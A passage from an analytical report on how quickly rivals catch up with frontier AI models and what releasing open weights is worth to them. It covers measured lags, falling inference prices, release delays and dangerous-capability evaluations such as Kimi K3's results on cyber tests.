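| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 |

### Why the lag differs between tasks

AISI's range of four to seven months comes partly from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did as well on these, at every level of difficulty, as the best models released four months before it. In the second, a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. The attack on one such network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

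AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If planning is the problem, followers could be equally far behind on other long tasks.

Developers can also prepare for public benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results place V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, compared with about eight months in CAISI's evaluation. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on PortBench, a secret test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 to 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92 to 95%. Tests on which both models score near the maximum can't show much of a gap, so including many of them in an average makes the follower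 look closer. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

Lags differ outside these fields too. In September 2026, open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. A general index may therefore be a poor guide for a rival interested in one particular capability.

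### Cycles of opening and closing

The lag also changes over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). In each era, a leading company finds a new way to improve its models and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, often with the help of distillation, and the gap closes until the next jump.

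The researchers chose benchmarks typical of each era and measured how long open models took to match its first important closed model:

- In the era of early scaling, Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 on their combined measure and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models passed GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.
- OpenAI began the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was only 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
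- The agentic era began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are too few to establish such a trend, and the result depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same agentic benchmarks, and open models needed six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the catch-up time falls by less than a third from the previous era.

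A developer that matches the first model of an era can still be behind the current leader. By the time the updated R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI had already released o3. A follower can therefore copy each new method faster than the last and still remain months behind if the leaders also release improvements more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

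The cycles affect how long a release would help a rival. The forward-looking lag is likely to be longest just after a jump, when followers have not yet learned the new method. An average over several years does not show this variation.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer little known outside the field, released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Its claim that training had cost just $6 million led many people to conclude that China had caught up. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

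Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's models lay near the expected trend in costs. A comparison with GPT-4 supports him. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as much. That reduction alone gives an r of 2.8. V3 was also the better model, with an ECI of 133 compared with 126, so the true r must be higher. This is consistent with Amodei's guess of about 4 a year.

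Comparisons with newer models fit the trend less well. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, speculatively, that o1 used ten times as much. R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview, and a tenfold fall in that time would mean an r of more than 600. But most of o1's estimated compute went into its base model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Cloutier and colleagues found that V3, released seven and a half months after GPT-4o, almost equalled it. If GPT-4o used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the implied r is about 55, near the top of the published estimates. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, or the figure for GPT-4o may be too high.

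The length of R1's lag also depends on the benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Raschka uses, the original R1 matched o1-preview, which had come out 130 days earlier. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, only the updated R1 closed the gap, and it came out twice as long after o1-preview. They add that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites and apps. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old, on 19 and Fable 5, then five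 weeks old, on 12.

Broader measurements gave longer lags. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, but more than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems. A preliminary ECI score of 155.5 put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Raschka's method gave a lag of 95 days. In advanced mathematics, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

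K3 was weakest in cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 cases on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this weakness. A developer that trains on a closed model's answers can learn only from those it collects, and closed models often refuse to help write attacks.

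On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access, although the simulation had no active defenders. A rival can therefore gain a dangerous ability from a model well behind the frontier.

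The forward-looking lag was about twice as long as the backward-looking one. Anthropic had announced its stronger Mythos Preview on April 7 and given only selected partners access. The analyst estimated its ECI at 161 and expected Chinese models to reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Moonshot's own trend gave a shorter central estimate of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 7.1 to 10.6 months.

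K3.1 Pro is a first test of that forecast. It scored above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5's ECI of 160 is almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro's ECI is similarly high, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview in seven months, slightly less than the low end of the forecast interval. But the Progress Index may overstate how capable Moonshot's model is. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 47 for K3.1 Pro and 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Intelligence Index, which comes from the same company as the Progress Index.

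### Why are the lags shorter than the calculated waits?

If the compute gap is 20-fold and the rival's budget grows 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month lag would require an r of about 70. A four-month lag would require an r of more than 3,000, which nobody has proposed for the industry as a whole. The measured lags must therefore have causes besides fast algorithmic progress.

One cause is that the largest training run does not always produce the best model. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used 167 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2, released the same month. The formula gives a wait of 19 months for that gap, but Moonshot's K2.5 passed Grok 4 on the ECI less than seven months after Grok 4's release. GPT-5 appeared a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with less compute, an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, although that figure is speculative.

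GPT-5 is therefore a better test of the formula. It used 22 times as much compute as Kimi K2, which gives a calculated wait of 11.5 months, but Moonshot's K2.6 passed GPT-5 after 8.4 months. Moonshot's training runs grew faster than the market for chips. If Cunningham's uncertain estimate for K3 is right, that model used eight times as much compute as K2 did a year earlier. With a growth factor of 8 instead of 2.5, the calculated wait falls to 8.5 months, close to the actual 8.4. One pair of models can't confirm the formula, but the agreement suggests that explaining Moonshot's case doesn't require an extraordinary r.

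Developers with less compute may have had more chips than outsiders assumed, partly by renting data centres elsewhere in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November 2026 that Z.ai had postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips after the US government tightened its rules on such rentals. If so, rented chips must have mattered a good deal. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at about 16 times China's, but national totals are a poor guide to the compute behind a particular model, because a company can concentrate its share on one training run.

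Distillation alone could close the rest of the difference. If it cuts the compute needed to a quarter, the wait to close a 20-fold compute gap falls from 11 months to six. Earlier open releases have a similar effect, since followers can reuse their weights and published methods. Faster catch-up progress also shortens the wait, but by less.

Chinese and American developers also mostly pre-train on the same, largely Western, internet, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She thinks Chinese companies are further behind in the specialised data for post-training, which may help explain why they do better on some tasks than on others.

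Some of the difference comes only from how the lag is measured. Training for particular benchmarks makes a follower look closer, and the choice of tests changed V4 Pro's measured lag by six months. Leaders also finish models long before releasing them. GPT-4 was complete 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable 5 was released about 114 days after Mythos finished training. Followers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the two delays shortens the measured lag. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for an extra month.

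Several of these causes could each explain most of the gap between calculation and observation. We therefore cannot infer r from a lag of six months, or say how much any one of them contributed to the catching up.

### Why the lags do not show what would happen without releases

Every lag was measured while developers were releasing strong models. Chinese companies built on Meta's weights, learned from DeepSeek's published methods and trained on the answers of closed American models. The estimates of r are circular for the same reason. If r were 4 without releases instead of 10, for example, the 11-month wait would become 16 months.

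Releases may also make some developers look less capable than they are. A company that can download a good model has less reason to train its own, so the measured lag may be longer than it would be without releases. For the leading Chinese developers, who do train their own models, this effect probably matters less than the help they get from other companies' work.

Keeping weights secret would not have removed all of this help, since followers also distil closed models and hire researchers from their developers. The measured lags include the effects of both open releases and closed models, and nobody has the evidence needed to separate them.

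In late 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted chip rentals. Mozilla had estimated in September that the lag was three to six months, and Tom's Hardware reported that it could grow to nine. If it does, that will show that outside help had kept the lag short, but not how much open weights contributed, because access to chips and to closed models changed together, while the weights that companies had already published stayed available.

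### The best alternative to a released model

A release's head start depends on the rival's best alternative. The rival could train an equal model itself or download equal weights from someone else, whichever is possible sooner:

H = min(T_own, T_public)

H is the head start, T_own is the time until the rival could finish an equal model of its own, and T_public is the time until another developer publishes equal weights. Both times start from the release date. If the rival already has access to an equal model, H is zero.

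A developer like Moonshot publishes its best models, so the time it needs to match a leading model is often similar to the time until an equal model is published. A university might need years to train an equal model but would probably wait only months for someone else to publish one. As long as developers keep publishing, the lag of the best open-weight models therefore limits the leading developer's head start over almost everyone who could not train an equal model.

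American companies no longer set this baseline by default. In November 2025, CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, Chinese developers led the field for most of 2026. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection have since released new American models.

An American release can therefore add nothing to a rival's general capability. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, 2026. It was the strongest American open-weight model, with 323 points on the Progress Index, but K3.1 Pro had 337 and had been public for almost four weeks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was in a similar position in August 2025. It had an ECI of 141, and eleven days earlier Alibaba had published a model with an ECI of 146. Both models took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.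 The scores' confidence intervals overlap, but even if the models were equally capable, OpenAI's release saved no training compute for a rival that already had Alibaba's weights.

A weaker model may still be useful because it is better at one task, small enough to run on cheaper hardware, or acceptable to a customer that refuses Chinese software. To find out whether it gives a rival a head start in a dangerous capability, one would have to compare it with public models on that capability, since a general index may not show the difference.

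The baseline also depends on what developers publish next. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Epoch AI describes companies shifting both toward and away from openness. Weights that are already public remain available, but if Chinese developers stopped publishing new ones, T_public would grow for every capability the existing weights lack. The head start from a new American release would also grow, but only up to the time the rival needs to train an equal model itself.

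## What is a released model worth before and after rivals can replace it?

A released model can do the same work years later, so it doesn't become less useful when replacing it takes less compute. But the advantage a rival gets from the release lasts only until the rival would have had an equal model anyway. For routine work with a fixed standard, such as filtering spam, a head start of a few months is worth little. The head start can be worth a great deal if the first user of a capability gains something permanent, or if defenders need the time to prepare for attacks.

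### Decay and obsolescence

Economists distinguish between decay and obsolescence. Decay is "the loss in the physical efficiency of an asset as it ages", according to an OECD definition quoted in Designing Buildings' *Decay*. A lathe that cuts fewer parts an hour as it ages has decayed. Obsolescence is a loss of value caused by the arrival of something better or cheaper. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statisticians, defines depreciation as the loss of value from both causes and treats the loss of productive efficiency separately. A lathe can therefore lose most of its resale value while still cutting as many parts an hour as it did when new.

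A model's weights don't wear out. Its knowledge of current events goes out of date, but users can supply recent documents or fine-tune the model. Apart from this, a model loses value only by becoming obsolete.

A model can become obsolete in the market faster than its replacement compute falls. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model from August 7 to December 11, 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it, although GPT-5 could still do everything it could do in August. At r = 10, its replacement compute fell by 55% in that time. But Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) write in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed the GPT-5 base model within three months. They compare leading models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which has to earn its money before a competitor or a successor overtakes it.

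### What a rival gains from earlier use

A simple formula separates the benefits of a head start:

W = H × (v − c) + S + L

W is what the release is worth to the rival, and H is the head start in months. Using the model is worth v more per month than using the best model the rival would otherwise have, and c is the extra monthly cost of running it. S is the training cost the rival avoids, and L is any advantage that lasts after the head start ends.

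OpenAI's accounts give an idea of v and c for a company with a great many customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion during GPT-5's four months as flagship and spent about $4 billion on the compute to serve its users. The remaining $2 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. These figures cover all of OpenAI's products, and Sevilla and colleagues say there is no clean way to decide how much of the research spending to attribute to GPT-5. A company that received the weights of such a model would avoid much of the $5 billion but would still need about $1 billion a month to serve as many people.

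But it could not expect the same income, because everyone else would have the weights too. In *The Price of Progress*, a study of what language models cost to run, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect companies that sell access to open-weight models to charge little more than the cost of the hardware. Competition passes most of the benefit on to customers. But a rival that uses the model for its own engineering or research keeps the benefit.

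The avoided training cost S depends on what the rival would have done without the release. S is zero if the rival would have waited for another developer to publish an equal model. If the rival would have trained its own, S is the cost of that training run and perhaps of some of the experiments before it. The final run for Kimi K3 cost an estimated $54 million, roughly OpenAI's gross profit every three or four days in late 2025. For a large company, S can therefore be small compared with the value of a few months' use. S matters more to a developer short of chips, because it can use the chips it frees up for other work.

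Customers are the most obvious source of a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues describe winner-takes-all effects, in which the company with the best model gains users, integrates the model into its other products and grows large enough to cut costs. Users then find it inconvenient to leave, even when other models are as good. They give the example of Google integrating its chatbot into its search engine and office software. A rival that gets a strong model early could win customers in the same way.

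How long such customers stay is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that fast-falling prices give customers little reason to stay with one provider, because a better and cheaper service will soon be available. But Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of Epoch AI's research on prices, notes that in practice users do not keep switching to the cheapest model. Sevilla and colleagues think business contracts keep customers for longer.

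Early success with a model can also help a developer raise money for the next one, because it persuades investors that the company is making progress. This benefit is probably weaker for a company that uses someone else's weights, since success with that model doesn't show that the company can train a good one itself.

### Why the first months are worth most

The weights save a recipient the most compute on the day of release, and prices show a similar pattern. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, this cost falls by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate would make the capability 75 times cheaper and the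 second about five times cheaper.

Suppose a company sells access to a new capability and has to match the lowest price. If it sells the same amount every month and the price keeps falling by 66% a quarter, it earns 66% of its future revenue in the first three months. If the price falls by 32% a quarter, that share is 32%. In practice, the fall slows and lower prices attract more customers, so the company earns less than 66% of the revenue in the first three months.

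Emberson and Roodman's possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive. If they are right, a public release ends the high prices for everyone, including the rivals who download the weights. Among those rivals, the ones with chips and customers ready on the first day would profit most.

Some uses of a model are valuable only to whoever gets there first. A patent goes to one applicant, and a secret flaw in widely used software is worth much less to an attacker after the manufacturer has fixed it. Pilz and colleagues also note that a small rise in performance can make a model useful for a new task, as when language models first wrote coherently enough to power chatbots. Developers who have passed such a threshold face little or no competition until others can afford to follow. A release that takes rivals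 just past the threshold helps them far more than one that slightly improves an already useful model.

### Tasks with a fixed standard

Many tasks have a level of performance beyond which further improvement hardly matters, which Pilz and colleagues call a practical performance ceiling. An application that responds to a fixed set of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rare words better, and a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a stronger language model. Face recognition had reached error rates as low as one in a thousand on one standard set of photographs.

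A released model that meets the standard still meets it after better models appear. But the rival gains only a head start from the release. For example, a hospital that starts summarising its records in March instead of September gains six months of summaries.

Pilz and colleagues argue that performance ceilings also help followers catch up. Better algorithms lower the cost of reaching the ceiling but can't take the leaders past it, so the leaders' advantage shrinks. They distinguish practical ceilings from technical ones, which a model reaches when it has learned everything its data and design allow. The evidence for technical ceilings came from a simplified experiment, and most applications seemed far from reaching one.

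Dangerous tasks can also require a fixed level of capability. If a model can give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon, it remains just as dangerous after a better model arrives. Compute may never have been much of an obstacle to training a dangerous model. DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon. Releasing such a small model saves a well-funded group very little compute, but the data and expertise behind it are harder to replace.

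### Tasks in which only relative strength counts

In a competitive task, a model's usefulness depends on which models the opponents have. Pilz and colleagues give trading, court cases and entertainment as examples of zero-sum competition, in which one side gains only by doing better than another. A slightly faster trading system can take nearly all the profit from a small pricing error. An older model may lose money to a newer one even if it analyses the market as well as before.

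Public weights give no recipient an edge over the others, since all of them can download the same file, but they reduce the advantage of anyone who already had a model that good. A trading firm that was 11 months behind can catch up at once if the developer has published its best model. The firm falls behind again at the next improvement, which may be only weeks away. To benefit for longer, it would have to keep receiving newer models or improve the released one faster than its competitors do.

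In a competitive task, the released model can therefore lose most of its value long before the rival could have trained an equal one. When r is low, the rival can have to wait years before it could train an equal model, but hardly any trading advantage from the original model would last that long.

### Can newer models protect against older ones?

If a dangerous capability spreads, developers with more compute will usually already have stronger models. Pilz and colleagues suggest using those models for defence, for example to find software flaws before a weaker model exploits them, detect attacks automatically or identify disinformation. Even when attackers' models are nearly as good, a large developer can run many more copies because it has more chips.

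This kind of defence works only where someone installs it. Kimi K3, for example, could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had initial access. A stronger model in an American data centre doesn't protect such a company unless the company uses that model to repair its network.

In some fields, attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have a better model. Pilz and colleagues write that a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They cite research showing that the balance between attack and defence varied widely across military technologies, and that missiles, for example, probably favoured the attacker. They think the spread of some models in biotechnology could be an unacceptable risk even if the leaders remain ahead.

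How much harm a release adds depends partly on how long defenders need. Suppose they start preparing on the day a leading model appears and need D months, and that attackers would get an equal model after H months without a release. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, the attackers can use them against unprepared targets for D months. Without the release, this period lasts D − H months, or no time at all if D is shorter than H. The release therefore adds

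E = min(D, H)

months of exposure. With a head start of 11 months and six months of preparation, defenders would have been ready in time without the release, and the release exposes them for the full six months. If they need 18 months, it lengthens the exposure from seven months to 18.

The calculation partly supports the argument that short head starts hardly matter, because the added exposure never lasts longer than the head start. But it also shows that a few months can determine whether defenders have a defence ready. The formula leaves out any help the public weights give defenders, who could use them to test their own systems. It also assumes that defences stay effective once in place, although attackers will get better models too.

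### Running a model without the leader's chips

A model is trained once, but it needs compute every time someone uses it. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving all of OpenAI's users in late 2025 cost about $1 billion a month, or roughly a dollar for each of ChatGPT's around 900 million weekly users. Running a released model for a few hundred people is therefore cheap, but serving a whole country takes a large number of chips.

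Those chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Export controls make the shortage worse for Chinese developers. A rival with too few chips gets the released model's full capability but can run the model on only part of its workload.

The newest models can be expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Tokens got cheaper, but the best models were larger and generated many more of them. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Among the most cost-efficient models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the progress over time coincided with higher spending.

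As newer models appear, the same work needs less compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that running costs in general may not remain a burden, because although users pay them at every use, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. A rival with a fixed number of chips can do three times as much work with a model that needs a third as much compute per task.

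A released model can become too expensive to run even though its weights are free. Suppose a company spends $10 million a month running one, and a year later it could train a model that does the same work at a third of the running cost. It would save about $6.7 million a month, so a $54 million training run would pay for itself in about eight months. If someone else publishes the more efficient model, the company can switch at once. The old model is then worth close to nothing for large-scale work, even though its answers are as good as before.

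### How fast do running prices fall?

Older estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of completing a whole benchmark instead. A cheap token is no bargain if the model needs ten times as many of them, as reasoning models often do. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They then kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted the equation

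log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(performance) + β₂ × t

Here t is time, and β₂ gives the yearly change in price at constant performance. Before the equation was fitted, scores were converted to a scale that allows for the limits at 0 and 100%.

On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On the AIME mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, was 4.7, but the interval of 0.7 to 32 means that prices may have risen. The study's summary estimate is a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. As in Epoch AI's study, prices fell fastest for high performance. On GPQA Diamond, they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

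To separate algorithmic progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which many companies can host. Their prices fell by a factor of 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Dividing by about 1.4 to allow for cheaper hardware leaves a factor of roughly 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. The intervals are wide: 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. The factor of 3 is the most useful figure for someone who runs downloaded weights on their own chips, because it leaves out changes in sellers' profits. Tadepalli notes that it is close to the rate for pre-training.

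Emberson and Roodman more recently estimated that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In their most striking example, reported by Pplware, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. The researchers warn that developers may train models for such benchmarks.

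Buyers who do not always choose the cheapest suitable model have probably saved much less. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers, scoring each model's capability from its benchmark results. From January 2025 to July 2026, the posted price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), a factor of 1.7. Individual models hardly got cheaper, and nearly all of the fall happened when new, more capable models went on sale at similar prices. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

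The result also depends on which benchmarks link older and newer models. Six benchmarks showed signs of leaked test questions. Removing them lowered the central estimate to about 29% a year and widened the interval to include zero, but barely changed the ranking of the models.

Zhu has no reliable result for the price per completed task. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported one, but Zhu withdrew that result in November. The index multiplies each model's price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to all earlier months. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year in logarithms, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48, and every interval includes zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson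 and Roodman's study, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | Price per token at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 9–900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open weights | The same, without cheaper hardware | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 3 times |
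| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Zhu, per token | Posted price at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Zhu, per task | Posted price times tokens used | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

Careful buyers who switch to the cheapest suitable model each time have cut their costs severalfold a year. How much ordinary customers have saved on finished work is less certain. The careful buyers' savings matter more for a rival choosing between an old released model and a newer one, because a chip shortage gives the rival a strong reason to switch.

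### When a few months matter

A company that uses a released model to answer customers' emails might otherwise have used a slightly weaker public model for seven months, until it could download an equal one. The release saves the company no training cost. It gains seven months of slightly better replies, minus any extra cost of running the model, and few of its customers will stay or leave because of the difference. Most ordinary uses of a released model are probably like this, although the total benefit can be large when millions of people share it.

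Research is different because its results accumulate. Pilz and colleagues say capable models might speed up work on algorithms and hardware, and expect large developers to benefit most because they can run the most copies. A rival that received the weights could use them in the same way, as far as its chips allow. If the model made the rival's research 20% faster during an 11-month head start, the rival would gain about two months of progress and keep that gain after the model was obsolete.

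The months before rivals can replace a model also matter when a single use can cause lasting harm. An attacker who needs a model for one operation doesn't care about its running costs or whether a better one will appear next year. If defenders can prepare, a release may give the attacker the only period in which the attack would work. If no defence is possible, keeping the weights secret only postpones the danger, but governments could still use an 11-month delay to restrict access to the materials an attacker needs, or to limit the spread of later models with the same ability.

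## What follows for repeated releases, delayed releases and export rules?

A developer that publishes every new model keeps its rivals level with itself for as long as it continues, however little compute it takes to replace the older models. Delaying each release weakens this effect, and a long enough delay removes it, but r is too uncertain for us to say exactly how long the delay should be. Rules that define dangerous models by their training compute also become less effective over time, because each year a smaller training run can produce the same capability.

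### A steady supply of new models

Suppose a leader finishes a new model every six months and a rival would match each one twelve months later. The leader finished model A a year ago and model B six months ago, finishes C today, and will then finish D, E and F on the same schedule. The table shows each developer's best model.

| Months from today | Leader | Rival, no releases | Rival, only C released | Rival, every model released from C on |
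|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | C | A | C | C |
| 6–12 | D | B | C | D |
| 12–18 | E | C | C | E |
| 18–24 | F | D | D | F |

If the leader publishes only C, the rival gets a single twelve-month head start. After a year it would have had C anyway, so the release no longer affects which model it has. If the leader publishes every model, the twelve-month lag disappears until the leader stops, then returns over the following year. The lag could become longer than before if the rival has meanwhile given up training its own models.

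The depreciation of C hardly matters to a rival that receives every release, because it switches to a newer model after six months. At r = 10, reproducing the old model at that point still takes 32% of the original compute. Suppose C took 10^26 FLOP to train and the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year. In two years, the newest release will embody 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, while a rival that received only C will have weights that anyone could reproduce with 10^24 FLOP.

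A higher r shortens the lag that the releases remove, but it lowers each model's replacement compute by much more. If r is 10 and both developers' budgets grow fivefold a year, a 50-fold compute gap produces the twelve-month lag in the example. The next table keeps the gap and budget growth fixed and varies r.

| r | Replacement compute one year after release | Lag that steady releases remove |
|---|---|---|
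| 2 | 50% | 20 months |
| 10 | 10% | 12 months |
| 20 | 5% | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7% | 8 months |

Raising r from 10 to 60 divides the embodied compute a single model retains after a year by six, but it shortens the lag by only a third. If the leader's compute grows faster than the rival's, the lag lengthens with each new model, and releasing everything gives the rival more every year.

A release can gain a rival at most the months until it could download an equal model from another developer. This makes it hard to assign responsibility. If two leaders publish equally good models at the same time, each can correctly claim that its own releases give the rival nothing it couldn't get from the other. But together they remove the rival's whole lag, which returns only if both stop releasing.

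### Waiting before release

If a developer withholds a model's weights for d months and the rival would need T months to get an equal model, the head start is

H = max(T − d, 0)

If T is 11 months, a six-month delay leaves the rival a head start of five months, and a delay of 11 months or more leaves none. Even then, the release can save the rival the compute it would need for its own training run.

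A developer can also delay every model by the same amount. The rival's lag is then d or T, whichever is shorter. In the example with models A to F, publishing each model six months late would leave the rival six months behind instead of twelve.

T depends on r. The table shows the head start that remains after different delays, for a 20-fold compute gap and a rival whose budget grows 2.5-fold a year. It leaves out the time needed to learn the methods and train the model.

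| Delay | r = 20 | r = 10 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 10 months |
| 18 months | 0 | 0 | 4 months |

If a developer thinks the three values of r are equally likely, the average T is 14 months, but a 14-month delay still leaves an expected head start of 2.7 months. This is because the rival has a one-in-three chance of gaining eight months, and the cases in which it would have caught up sooner do not offset that gain, since a head start cannot be negative.

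The measured lags of three to eight months are also an uncertain basis for choosing a delay, because T would probably grow if leading developers all delayed their releases. A developer can at least shorten a delay that is too long, but it cannot undo a release.

A developer can avoid estimating T by publishing a model only once equally capable weights are already public. The head start is then zero, provided the public weights are also equal in dangerous capabilities. But if every leading developer followed this rule, the best public models would always come from developers further behind, and users would get new capabilities only as fast as those developers could supply them.

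A delay can also have a more limited aim, which is to give defenders the D months they need to prepare once the model is finished. Attackers get an equal model after d or T months, whichever comes first, so defenders are exposed for

max(D − min(d, T), 0)

months. If defenders need six months and the rival would need at least six, a six-month delay is enough, and the developer doesn't have to know whether T is 9 or 22. If D is longer than T, no delay can protect them completely.

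### What does a delay cost?

A delay deprives users of a capability or makes them pay for a closed model in the meantime. It also affects people whose work makes AI safer. In its 2025 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that open weights benefit, among others, small research groups that study model safety or defences against cyberattacks, governments and independent researchers who can examine the weights for risks, and small companies with specialist knowledge. It noted that many of the leading translation applications came from small developers who used open-weight models. If defenders need the weights to prepare, withholding them from everyone could make D longer.

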